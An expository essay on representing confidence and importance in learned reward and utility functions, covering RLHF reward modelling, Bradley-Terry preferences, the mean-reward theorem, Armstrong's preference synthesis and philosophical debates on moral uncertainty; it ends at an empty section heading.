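# Representing Confidence and Importance in Learned Reward and Utility Functions

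## Confidence, importance and how a reward function is learned

A reward function gives a number to each outcome, or to each response an AI system might produce. Training adjusts the system to produce outcomes or responses with high numbers. Developers of language models rarely write the function by hand, because nobody can spell out in advance what makes one answer to an open question better than another. Instead, they collect human judgements and fit the function to them. A utility function is a more general notion from economics and philosophy. It ranks outcomes for an agent, whether or not anyone trains the agent on it. Both functions usually give each outcome one number.

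Suppose an assistant plans lunches for a large canteen and holds two values. The first is that lunch should be a pleasure for the diners. The assistant gives this a 0.9 probability of being right, and a weight of 10 if it is. The second is that the suffering of shrimp counts morally. The assistant gives this a probability of only 0.09, but a weight of 100 if it is right, because the canteen serves so many shrimp. Probability times weight is 9 for both values, so an assistant that goes by expected value would rate a menu that pleases the diners and one that spares the shrimp equally.

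An assistant that had stored only the two 9s would still see the tie, but it could not update the values correctly. If new work on shrimp nervous systems raised the 0.09 to 0.5, the shrimp value would become 50. The assistant could not calculate this from the 9 alone, because a 9 made from 0.9 and 10 can never rise above 10. Nor could it work out what to investigate next, since it would not know that certainty could add 91 to the shrimp value and only 1 to the diners' pleasure. It would also miss the difference in risk. By the assistant's own estimates, sparing the shrimp has a 91 per cent chance of achieving nothing, compared with 10 per cent for pleasing the diners.

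Confidence is the probability that a system or person assigns to a value judgement being correct. Importance is how much the value should weigh in a decision if the judgement is correct. Robustness is how stable that confidence is when new information arrives. A neuroscientist who has read for twenty years and a student who made up a number on the spot may both have a confidence of 0.09 in the same value judgement about shrimp, but the next study will change the student's confidence much more.

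These definitions follow the philosopher Michael Smith, who drew the distinction to argue that value judgements cannot simply be desires (Smith (2009), *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, a reprint of a 2002 paper). Philosophers often call confidence "certitude" or "credence". In *Normative certitude for expressivists*, Ridge (2018) gives the example that he is more certain that pain is bad than that white lies are permissible. The usual test of confidence is what odds would get a person to bet on the judgement, for stakes that can be anything the person cares about. Neither confidence nor importance automatically takes priority. In his review of Smith, *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, Lenman (2003) remarks that great confidence about something minor sometimes outweighs slight confidence about something major, and sometimes does not.

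Confidence ranges from 0 to 1, while importance has no upper limit and no natural unit, so reducing the assistant's weights from 10 and 100 to 1 and 10 would not change any decision between the menus.

### Ignorance, noise and disagreement

People who work on reward models (the neural networks that supply the reward during training) use the word "uncertainty" for several things besides low confidence in a value. Suppose a hundred people are asked to rate the same reply, and their ratings vary. Some of this variation is choice noise, because someone who gives the reply a 7 on Monday might give it a 6 on Thursday without any change in what they value. Lasting disagreement also contributes, since some raters want short replies and others want thorough ones. If only five of the hundred have answered so far, there is also ignorance of the group's average, which the other ninety-five ratings would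 remove.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes the three as a sum. For a fresh rating *y* of an item *x*, given the data *D* collected so far,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\bar\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}[\tau^2\mid D]+\mathrm{Var}(m\mid D)$$

The term $\bar\sigma^2$ is choice noise, the average variance of one person's repeated ratings. The term $\tau^2$ is disagreement, the spread between the scores that different people would settle on given unlimited care. The last term is ignorance of *m*, the group's mean score, and only this term shrinks as more ratings are collected. Lail adds that one rating per person per item is not enough to separate noise from disagreement.

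Ignorance, at least, can be separated from other sources of uncertainty. Lail had a language model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice with various biases and predict how each would fall, then combined the predictions with up to ten rolls per die. As rolls were added, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's own randomness stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, near the true value of 0.892. The test didn't involve opinions, so it doesn't show how to tell a wavering rater from a divided group.

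The standard vocabulary doesn't separate noise from disagreement either, since both are classed as "aleatoric" uncertainty. Machine learning papers use that term for randomness that no amount of data removes, and "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from ignorance. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models from ETH Zurich, defines the pair this way. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, classes disagreement among annotators as aleatoric and treats their ratings as noisy samples of a single score, so it models a lasting dispute about what is good as if some annotators had made mistakes.

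Low confidence in a value resembles ignorance, but ratings may not resolve it. A survey could show what every diner thinks about shrimp without showing whether the diners are right.

### From comparisons to rewards

The usual way of learning a reward from people is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers train a language model to imitate good answers, fit a reward model to human comparisons of answers, and then train the language model to earn high reward. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

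One of Liu and colleagues' examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The user prefers the longer answer, and the only feedback recorded for training is that preference. Some labelling interfaces also let people rate how much better the preferred answer is. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers in early work with an eight-point scale reduced the ratings to a win or loss before training the reward model.

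Getting from wins and losses to numbers takes an assumption about how choices come about. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo's work of 1929 on the playing strengths of competitors and to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. For a prompt *x* and two responses *a* and *b*,

$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

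where $a \succ b$ means that the judge prefers *a*. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Read in the other direction, the gap is the logarithm of the odds: if people choose *a* nine times for every once they choose *b*, the gap is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from noise in a judge's choices. Each time the judge compares two responses, they perceive each one's reward plus a new random error and pick the response with the larger total. The formula holds if the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the same formula from disagreement between annotators.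 Each annotator has a fixed bias and always makes the same choice for a given pair, so chance enters only when developers draw an annotator from the population. A probability of 0.9 may therefore mean that every annotator picks *a* 90% of the time, or that 90% of annotators always pick it.

In both derivations, the reward is a fixed number and the randomness is in the choices. *RewardUQ* concludes that, under this model, the only uncertainty about the reward comes from not knowing its value. Standard reward models do not report even this uncertainty, because they output a single estimate.

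To fit one, a developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters θ until the observed choices are as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the model already scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with the largest changes for the pairs the model has most wrong. If annotators judged one pair many times and split 90 to 10, these changes would cancel out at a gap of 2.2 between the two scores. But Sun and colleagues point out that a given response typically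 appears in only one comparison, so the network has to estimate its reward from what it has learned about similar text.

Only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted preference, because anything added to both cancels in the subtraction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't determine where zero lies, or whether a medical answer and a limerick that both score 3 are equally good. Developers set the zero by convention, for example by making the rewards average to zero. Zeng and colleagues note that once one reference reward has a value, a single reward function fits the data best. In that sense reward differences are identified, meaning that enough comparisons would determine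 them uniquely, as long as the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. The assumption fails when preferences are circular, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The unit of reward is also a convention, because the formula assumes choice noise of a standard size. If the noise and every true gap in reward were both twice as large, people would make each choice just as often, and the fitted rewards would be the same.

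### From rewards to behaviour

A language model that maximised the learned reward without any restraint would soon leave the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Lambert lists what developers then see: repeated phrases, sudden switches of language, tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer. The common remedy, which most RLHF implementations still use in 2026, is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. With π for the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference, the objective is

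$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the new model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and the coefficient β determines how strongly training penalizes it.

This problem has an exact solution. Divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and the quantity to average becomes $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$. Apart from a term that does not depend on π, that average is itself a KL divergence, between π and the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the best π is the reweighted reference:

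$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, training only approaches this optimum, because computing *Z*(*x*) means summing over every possible response.

*Z*(*x*) cancels when two responses are compared, so the odds between them are the reference odds times exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the reference model produces *a* and *b* equally often and the reward gap is 2.2. With β at 1, the optimal model produces *a* nine times as often as *b*, the same ratio in which people chose them. With β at 0.5 the ratio is 81 to 1, and with β at 0.1 it is about 3.5 billion to 1. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt again makes no difference, but multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the ratio unless the developer multiplies β by the same constant.

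The same 2.2 therefore has two roles. The reward model learned it because people picked *a* nine times in ten, so it reflects how consistent their choices were. In the optimum, it also determines how far the language model should depart from its earlier behavior to favor *a*, as one would expect a measure of importance to do.

### What a utility function fixes

Economists derive single numbers differently. Suppose a person can rank any two options (their preferences are complete), and whenever they prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, they also prefer *a* to *c* (their preferences are transitive). Then, for a finite list of options, some function gives one option a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2 and 300 represent a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2 and 3 do.

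Preferences between gambles reveal more about a utility function than preferences between certain outcomes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if a person's preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the person chooses as if to maximise expected utility. The utility function is then unique up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, but the ratios between differences in utility are fixed. Suppose a diner likes soup least and a banquet most, and is indifferent between curry for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the banquet and soup otherwise. Soup, curry and the banquet could then have utilities of 0, 1 and 10, or 20, 40 and 220. In both cases, the gap between soup and curry is a tenth of the gap between soup and the banquet.

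Lambert calls the theorem the designer's licence for building such functions, but gives reasons to doubt that people meet its conditions: preferences drift over time, and the way a screen displays the options changes what people choose. Frank Ramsey's version of the result adds probabilities. Ridge explains that an agent whose preferences satisfy Ramsey's axioms behaves as if it had both a utility function and a probability function, and that both can be recovered from its choices. This seems to offer a way to infer importance and confidence from behaviour alone, though it is far from obvious that it works when the uncertainty is about a value rather than a fact about the world.

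On one view, a single number is enough, because confidence and importance affect a choice only through their product. On another, an evaluation contains two separate quantities, and a system that merges them loses information. A third view is that preferences determine the product but not how it divides into confidence and importance. The disagreement is about what can be inferred from comparisons, whether anyone can measure the strength of a preference, what it means when people disagree, and whether any decision needs confidence separately.

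## The view that one number is enough

An assistant that keeps only the two 9s will plan today's lunch just as well as one that keeps the four numbers behind them. People who think one number is enough consider this the normal case. A system that maximises expected utility compares the average results of its options, which it can calculate from average rewards. The comparison comes out the same whether a low number reflects doubt or triviality.

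### The mean-reward theorem

The standard proof that one number is enough comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches an expert act and infers the reward the expert is pursuing. Usually, more than one reward could explain the behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir describe an expert who keeps returning to one state (a situation the expert can be in). The expert may value that state itself, or either of two others that the same behaviour also reaches. Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a probability distribution over reward functions, then look for the policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that does best on average across that distribution.

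On this view, the right policy is the one that would be best if the mean reward were known to be correct. The mean reward of a state is the average of the rewards that the candidate functions give it, weighted by each candidate's probability.

The proof is short. Fix a policy π and a starting state *s*. The policy and the workings of the world together determine how often the system can expect to visit each state *s′*, with later visits counting for less. Call this discounted number of visits *w*(*s′*). The value of the policy is then

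$$V^{\pi}(s,R)=\sum_{s'}w(s')\,R(s')$$

No reward appears in *w*, so *w* is the same whichever candidate is correct. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{\pi}(s,R)\big]=\sum_{s'}w(s')\,\mathbb{E}[R(s')]=V^{\pi}(s,\bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean reward. Every policy has the same expected score under the uncertain reward as it would have under $\bar R$, so the same policy comes out on top. In the canteen, a week with three days of the diners' favourite menu and two days of the shrimp-free one is worth 3 × 9 + 2 × 9 = 45, however each 9 divides into confidence and importance.

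Ramachandran and Amir proved this for a finite set of states. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to continuous states, such as the positions of a robot arm, provided total rewards are bounded.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also seems to support this view because, as *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out, it needs only one number per outcome to cover uncountably many gambles. A defender of the single number must then treat doubt about a value as another gamble. Philosophers who treat doubt between rival moral theories this way call the resulting rule maximising expected choiceworthiness.

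### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about expected totals, and Ramachandran and Amir overstate it slightly. They measure a policy by its loss, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the true reward. They claim that the mean reward minimises expected loss however one combines the losses from different starting states (for every *p*-norm), but their proof works if the losses are added.

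The mean reward can be insufficient for a designer who cares which losses occur together. Suppose that reward functions A and B are equally likely and that there are two starting states. The policy that is best for the mean reward loses 1 in the first state if A is true, and 1 in the second if B is true. Another policy loses 1 in the first state and 1.1 in the second if A is true, and nothing if B is true. If the designer adds the losses across states, the averages over A and B are 1 for the first policy and 1.05 for the second, so the first is better. But if the designer takes the square root of the sum of their squares, the averages are 1 and about 0.74, so the second is better.

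Even with simple addition, the mean identifies the policy with the smallest expected loss but not the size of that loss. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the general point that replacing an uncertain reward with its average preserves every policy's expected utility but not its Bayesian regret, which is this expected loss. Suppose the canteen can serve only one of its two menus, and the two value judgements are independent. An assistant that knew which judgements were correct would choose the shrimp-free menu in the 9 per cent of cases where shrimp count, and otherwise please the diners. It would score 17.19 on average. Without that knowledge, it would average 9 with either menu. The regret is therefore 8.19, which is also the most that learning about the judgements could add to the expected score. An assistant that treated the two 9s as certain would calculate a regret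 of zero.

The proof also assumes that *w* is independent of which reward function is correct. This can fail when the system is unsure both how the world works and what is valuable. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that shrimp can suffer, and gives them a weight of 100 if they can. The kitchen has a numbing bath with a 50 per cent chance of working. Multiplying the averages gives an expected harm of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. But with the same averages, the expected harm is 0 if the bath works on exactly those nervous systems that can suffer, and 50 if it works only on those that can't.

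Ramachandran and Amir avoid the problem by assuming that the system knows how the world works. The proof by Schwarzer and colleagues explicitly assumes independence. A defender of the one-number view can often restore independence by describing outcomes in more detail. For example, "the bath failed on an animal that can suffer" can be a separate outcome with its own number, and the joint probabilities then account for any dependence between the failure and the animal's capacity to suffer. The list of outcomes gets longer, but each outcome still needs only one number.

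Learning also breaks the link between *w* and ignorance. If the system learns more about the reward while it is still acting, a good policy will respond, and the states the system visits will then depend on which reward function is correct. Armstrong (2020), in *Probabilities, weights, sums*, states that probabilities and weights play the same role if an agent won't learn anything more that helps it tell reward functions apart. For example, $R_1$ might be a reward function for the diners' pleasure and $R_2$ one for the shrimp. One assistant might think $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equally likely to be the whole truth. A second might be certain that both matter, at half weight each. A third might give equal odds to $1.5R_1-0.5R_2$ and $1.5R_2-0.5R_1$, each of which counts one of the values as a harm. The mean reward function is $0.5R_1+0.5R_2$ in all three cases, so the assistants serve the same lunches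 until they learn something.

Another objection is that the mean reward can produce behaviour unlike the expert's. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports that Choi and Kim raised it in 2011. The average includes reward functions, possibly infinitely many, under which the expert's choices would have been mistakes, and these can pull the learned policy away from the expert's. This is a problem if the goal is imitation, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. By the same linearity, a policy that is best under each of several reward functions is also best under their average, so the learned policy can depart from the expert's only because of candidates under which the expert erred. A learner that gives those candidates substantial probability should sometimes depart from the expert's behaviour. If it departs too often, the distribution probably includes too many implausible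 reward functions.

### Armstrong's weighted preferences

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda of June 2019 is the most developed attempt to give a whole person a single utility function. Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had already helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explains that he therefore looks for preferences inside people's mental models. For example, someone on the way to the cinema imagines the evening with and without a friend, and judges that it would be better with one. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because the mental model covers only a tiny part of the world.

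Armstrong gives each partial preference a weight, which he defines as its intensity. Only the relative weights matter. The procedure groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person has never considered, and adds them up according to weight. Most conflicts then end in compromise. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies might do charity work and play violent games online. Preferences about one's own identity are more fragile, so Armstrong suggests combining them to protect whichever is least satisfied. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others.

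So far the weight has measured importance, but Armstrong also lowers it to reflect lower confidence in extreme situations, such as what people should do if plants turned out to be conscious. Familiar concepts, including that of a plant, may break down there, and the person should be less certain of any judgement that uses them. Armstrong remarks that one could raise the uncertainty instead of lowering the weight, since many formalisms lead to the same result. He adds that the person may feel no doubt, so the lower weight reflects the caution of whoever designs the procedure. In the finished function, a passionate conviction about conscious plants could have the same weight as a mild preference about dinner. This does no harm as long as nobody learns more about conscious plants, by the equivalence that Armstrong spelled out a year later.

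Armstrong wants to end up with a utility function mainly for the sake of stability. Someone with inconsistent preferences might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse again. People usually notice the cycle and stop, but where they stop depends on the order in which the desserts appeared. Armstrong expects that people who gain more control over their own minds will remove such inconsistencies anyway, as some investment bankers have already trained themselves to maximise expected money. He would rather fix a function at the start than let preferences drift. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations than other ways of describing goals. Ramachandran and Amir make a similar case for rewards, since a system that knows the reward can compute a new policy when its environment changes.

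Charlie Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, is sympathetic but thinks the scheme has too many parts designed by hand. Image recognition improved when researchers replaced hand-made features with large models and more computing power, and Steiner suspects that value learning will improve the same way. He also thinks that extracting partial preferences hides much of the difficulty, because the AI must recover the mental model behind each judgement as well as the judgement itself. He distrusts letting people's views about their own preferences adjust the weights, since people often say things about their preferences that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out.

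In an interview with the Future of Life Institute a few months after the agenda appeared, Armstrong partly answers this. He says that any method has to make many choices, and that he wrote his down so other people could see them. If a small change to the procedure led to disaster, that would be a sign that the whole approach had gone wrong. He agrees that finding the partial preferences is the more important half of the project, and thinks it is largely a job for neuroscience. For example, if researchers think a pattern of brain activity represents hunger, they can check whether it predicts eating. The agenda also partly guards against Steiner's last worry, because a weakly held view about one's preferences need not override a strong preference about the world.

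Other readers doubted that there was anything to extract. One commenter on Steiner's post called preferences too leaky an abstraction, arguing that people have good or bad feelings about mental actions and that observers then describe these feelings as preferences. Armstrong answers such doubts by saying that he is constructing a utility function, not discovering one. Another reader valued positive conscious experience but did not know how to extend that value to every possible physical system, or see how standard machine learning could do so. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet, and placed the problem in an earlier stage of the agenda, where the AI works out what people's concepts refer to.

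These objections are mostly about whether anyone could build the function. They give no reason to think that, if someone did build it, each outcome would need a second number. One of Armstrong's own answers is a stronger objection to using a single number. He told the interviewer that an AI could make do with indirect evidence about preferences, provided it accounted well for its uncertainty. Such an AI would preserve anything that might be valuable until it had a better idea of what people wanted. To do that, it has to distinguish the weights that are low because of doubt from those that are low for other reasons, which it can't do if each weight already includes the doubt.

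### Cheap to compute and easy to compare

Much of the appeal of a single number is practical. Ramachandran and Amir estimate the mean reward by drawing many samples from the distribution and finding the best policy for each, which takes a lot of computation even with the shortcuts they devised. Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a neural network directly on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, minimising the squared error of its output. The mean minimises expected squared error, so with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the output converges to the mean reward, which is the number the theorem uses. The method came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour and also did well on simulated robot tasks. The convergence guarantee does not apply to the reward models used for language models, because developers fit those to choices between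 responses whose true rewards nobody knows.

Single numbers are also easy to compare. A system needs some rule to compare a 90 per cent chance of 10 with a 9 per cent chance of 100, and taking the mean is the simplest. The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so the averaging argument still holds when the penalty is included. However, a designer who fears errors in the reward model may prefer to train on a lower effective reward.

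### When new evidence arrives

Suppose the canteen assistant learns of two studies, one on each value, and each study multiplies the odds that the value judgement is correct by ten. For the diners' pleasure, a confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 90 to 1, or a confidence of about 0.99. For the shrimp, odds of about 0.1 to 1 become roughly even, and the confidence rises to just under 0.5. The table also gives the results for studies that divide the odds by ten.

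| Value | Confidence | Importance | Product before | Odds × 10 | Odds ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diners' pleasure | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Shrimp suffering | 0.09 | 100 | 9 | 49.7 | 1.0 |

Evidence of equal strength has sent two identical numbers to very different places. In general, if the product is *m*, the confidence is *p* and the evidence multiplies the odds by *k*, the new product is

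$$m'=m\cdot\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,p}$$

Confidence appears in the formula separately from the product. With *m* = 9 and *k* = 10, the answer is 9 if the assistant was already certain and close to 90 if its confidence was close to zero.

The three assistants with the same mean also respond differently to evidence. If conclusive evidence favours the first candidate, the assistant that was unsure whether $R_1$ or $R_2$ was correct now considers only the diners. The assistant that was certain of both values had no rival candidates, so its behaviour doesn't change. The third adopts $1.5R_1-0.5R_2$ and starts to count shrimp welfare against a menu.

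A single number is therefore enough for choosing, under the conditions of the theorem, but not for learning. Defenders can accept this and split the system into a learner, which keeps and updates the whole distribution, and a chooser, which receives only the current mean. Ramachandran and Amir's own method works this way, since it samples the distribution and returns the average. The learner does not even have to store probabilities. The network that Schwarzer and colleagues train takes observed behaviour as its input, so a developer who has kept the observations can add new ones and compute a new mean. Developers of language models could do much the same by keeping the old comparisons and refitting the reward model when more arrive.

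I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

This view depends on the chooser having no influence over what the learner finds out. Suppose the shrimp study will either multiply the odds by ten or divide them by ten, and is equally reliable whichever answer is true. The assistant's own estimates imply a 16 per cent chance that the product will rise to 49.7 and an 84 per cent chance that it will fall to about 1. The probability-weighted average is still 9, so that is the right number to act on until the result is known.

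Suppose the assistant can choose who runs the study, a seafood company or an animal charity, and the learner will believe whatever either reports. The expected value of sparing the shrimp then depends on whom the assistant hires. Armstrong calls a learning process unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. If the process is riggable, the mean changes with the chooser's plans, so the learner has no single mean to give it. Even in an unriggable process, a chooser that has only the mean can't work out what to investigate.

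## The view that evaluations have two separate quantities

The canteen assistant has to keep confidence and importance separate to respond properly to new evidence. Smith argued for the same separation on different grounds, by asking what kind of mental state a value judgement is. Cognitivists think it is a belief, so someone who judges that pleasure is good believes something about pleasure. Non-cognitivists think it is a desire, or something close to one, such as approval or a plan. Smith, a cognitivist, argued that desires have too little structure to be value judgements. If he is right, a single reward may have the same defect, since it has only a size.

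### One strength for two jobs

Value judgements resemble beliefs in some ways and desires in others. Someone who judges that an action is desirable can be more or less confident of this, and more or less justified, as with any belief. But if they are rational, the judgement can also motivate them to act, without any extra desire to do what they value. Non-cognitivists can easily explain this motivation, so Smith challenges them to explain how value judgements can vary in confidence and justification.

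He argues that value judgements can vary independently in confidence, importance and robustness. For example, the philosopher Nicholas Makins says in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2021) that he is equally confident that lying is wrong and that torturing an innocent person is wrong, but he thinks torture is much worse. A desire, by contrast, seems to vary only in its strength and in how stable that strength is over time. Stability can account for robustness, which leaves strength to account for both confidence and importance.

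Confidence and importance don't always rise and fall together. As MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), someone might have little confidence that an autonomous life has great value in itself, but a lot of confidence that bodily pleasure has moderate value. If the strength of a desire measures importance, this person's desire for autonomy is stronger, and their doubt about its value isn't represented. If strength measures confidence, their desire for pleasure is stronger, even though they think pleasure is only moderately valuable. A belief can represent both quantities because its content can include a degree of value, as when someone is 20 per cent sure that autonomy is very good.

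The philosopher Allan Gibbard holds that to judge that one ought to do something is to plan to do it. Plans are even less suited than desires to representing two separate quantities, because it is doubtful that plans come in degrees at all.

Makins notes that a non-cognitivist could deny the premise that value judgements vary in both ways. Few do, because almost everybody has at some point been unsure whether something was wrong, and MacAskill and colleagues report that leading non-cognitivists agree that their theory has to allow for this uncertainty. They also found an earlier version of Smith's argument in a 1990 Swedish-language textbook by Lars Bergström.

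Smith adds that neither confidence nor importance should always override the other in deciding what people do. Multiplying the two is the simplest rule that meets this constraint. Suppose someone has 0.95 confidence in a value with an importance of 2, for a product of 1.9. A rival value in which they have 0.05 confidence loses if its importance is 20 (a product of 1) and wins if its importance is 100 (a product of 5).

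In this example, someone who had stored only the products 1.9, 1 and 5 would make the same choices, as the mean-reward theorem implies. Smith's argument is therefore evidence against the single number as a description of what a person thinks, but not as a guide to what the person should do next.

### Desires about desires

An obvious repair is to use two desires, one about the other. People have desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may wish that cigarettes did not appeal to him. Suppose that when Mary judges that she should keep her promises, she wants to want to keep them. The strength of the desire she wants to have could then be the importance of promises, and the strength of her wish to have it could be her confidence.

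Smith objects that this is arbitrary, since nothing explains why the strengths should not play the opposite roles. That is perhaps the weaker of his two objections, because a non-cognitivist could answer that one assignment fits people's behavior better than the other. His other objection is that neither assignment fits. As Lenman explains it in his review, Mary is moved only by her wish to have a desire, not by the desire she merely wishes she had, however strong she wishes it were. Her strongest wish would therefore always win, and low confidence in something very important could never outweigh high confidence in something trivial.

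Confidence has to scale importance down, to zero if necessary. Adding the strengths of Mary's lower desire and her wish can't do that, even if she usually has both and both motivate her. Importance would still affect what she does when she had no confidence at all. For example, a desire of strength 100 for something she is sure is worthless would outweigh a total of 50 for something she is sure is good.

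MacAskill and colleagues raise two more difficulties. First, confidence has a maximum of 1, but nobody has explained what a maximally strong desire would be. Second, a person can want to have a desire for reasons unrelated to whether it is a good one. If a demon threatens to harm Mary's family unless she wants to keep all her promises, she will very strongly want to have that desire, but she won't become any more confident that promises matter.

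### Beliefs about a better judge

Lenman tries a different repair by giving the non-cognitivist some beliefs. When Lenman wonders whether he ought to do something, he is wondering whether an improved version of himself (which might just mean a clever and fully informed one) would want him to do it. His confidence is how sure he is that his improved self would want it, and importance is how strongly he thinks his improved self would want it. For example, he is quite sure that his improved self would want him to stop smoking, but has no idea whether his improved self would want him to get married now.

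The theory remains non-cognitivist because the actual Lenman's desire to follow the imagined man's advice is what makes that man an improvement. This looks circular, since that desire should count as a value judgement too. Lenman answers that the desire meets the same test, because a clever and fully informed Lenman would also want the actual Lenman to follow his advice.

Lenman's account has more structure than Smith asked for. Besides confidence and importance, it includes how much Lenman wants to do the particular thing and how much he wants to follow his better self in general. He uses these to explain weakness of will, in which someone judges that they ought to act but doesn't much care. A second version of the account divides importance in two. A person may think it would be awful to have no appetite for bodily pleasure, and also that the appetite should be mild. To that person, having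 the appetite is very important but the pleasures are not.

Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, independently reached a similar position, starting from Smith's own theory. Smith thinks that to call an action desirable is to say that you would advise yourself to do it if you were fully informed and had coherent desires. Ridge doubts that everyone means this by the word. Some people would insist that a good adviser must also be altruistic, and full information might make a person jaded. The Muggletonians, a religious sect, thought reason and knowledge were harmful, and would have seen their fully informed selves as something like Satan. Ridge therefore lets each speaker's desires determine what kind of adviser to follow. Confidence is then ordinary confidence about what such an adviser would recommend, and importance is how much the adviser would approve.

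This gives the right pattern of behaviour. Suppose someone thinks their adviser would approve of pleasure more than knowledge, but is less sure that the adviser would approve of pleasure at all. The less sure they are, the more pleasure they should require before giving up some knowledge.

Ridge himself raises the main objection, which is that people can also doubt whether they have chosen the right adviser. MacAskill and colleagues make the same objection forcefully. A utilitarian may be certain that a vegetarian diet increases happiness and still wonder whether happiness is what matters. However Lenman describes his better self, he can be certain what that person would want and unsure whether it is right. Lenman's theory represents only doubt about what that person would want, which is a matter of fact.

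Ridge replies that the problem arises only in a narrow range of cases. Ordinary people understand the question of how sure they are that pleasure is good for its own sake. They may not understand the question of how sure they are of their concept of goodness, and a theory of ordinary judgements need not make sense of a question that puzzles them. This is a fair defence of a theory about how people talk, but it would not help a designer who trained a reward model to predict what well-informed annotators would choose. The model's confidence would apply only to its predictions about the annotators, and not to whether they are the right people to follow.

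In 2007 Ridge tried to fill the gap by making confidence depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow the adviser, compared with their other desires. MacAskill and colleagues object that a change in unrelated desires would then change a person's moral confidence. Suppose a man's desire to follow his adviser has a strength of 10, and his other desires also average 10. He then falls in love, and the average of the others rises to 20. The relative strength of his moral desire has halved, so Ridge's account implies that he should be less certain of every moral judgement he makes. A sudden craving for ice cream would have a similar but smaller effect. Using absolute strength avoids this problem, but then a depression that weakened all his desires would also wipe out his moral confidence, and depressed people do not generally stop being sure that cruelty is wrong.

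Lenman and Ridge partly answer Smith's claim that no non-cognitivist could separate confidence from importance. They separate the two for everyday judgements, but they do so by adding a belief, and with it a quantity that runs from 0 to 1 and responds to evidence. Their success therefore gives little support to the view that a single number is enough.

### A graded attitude to a graded response

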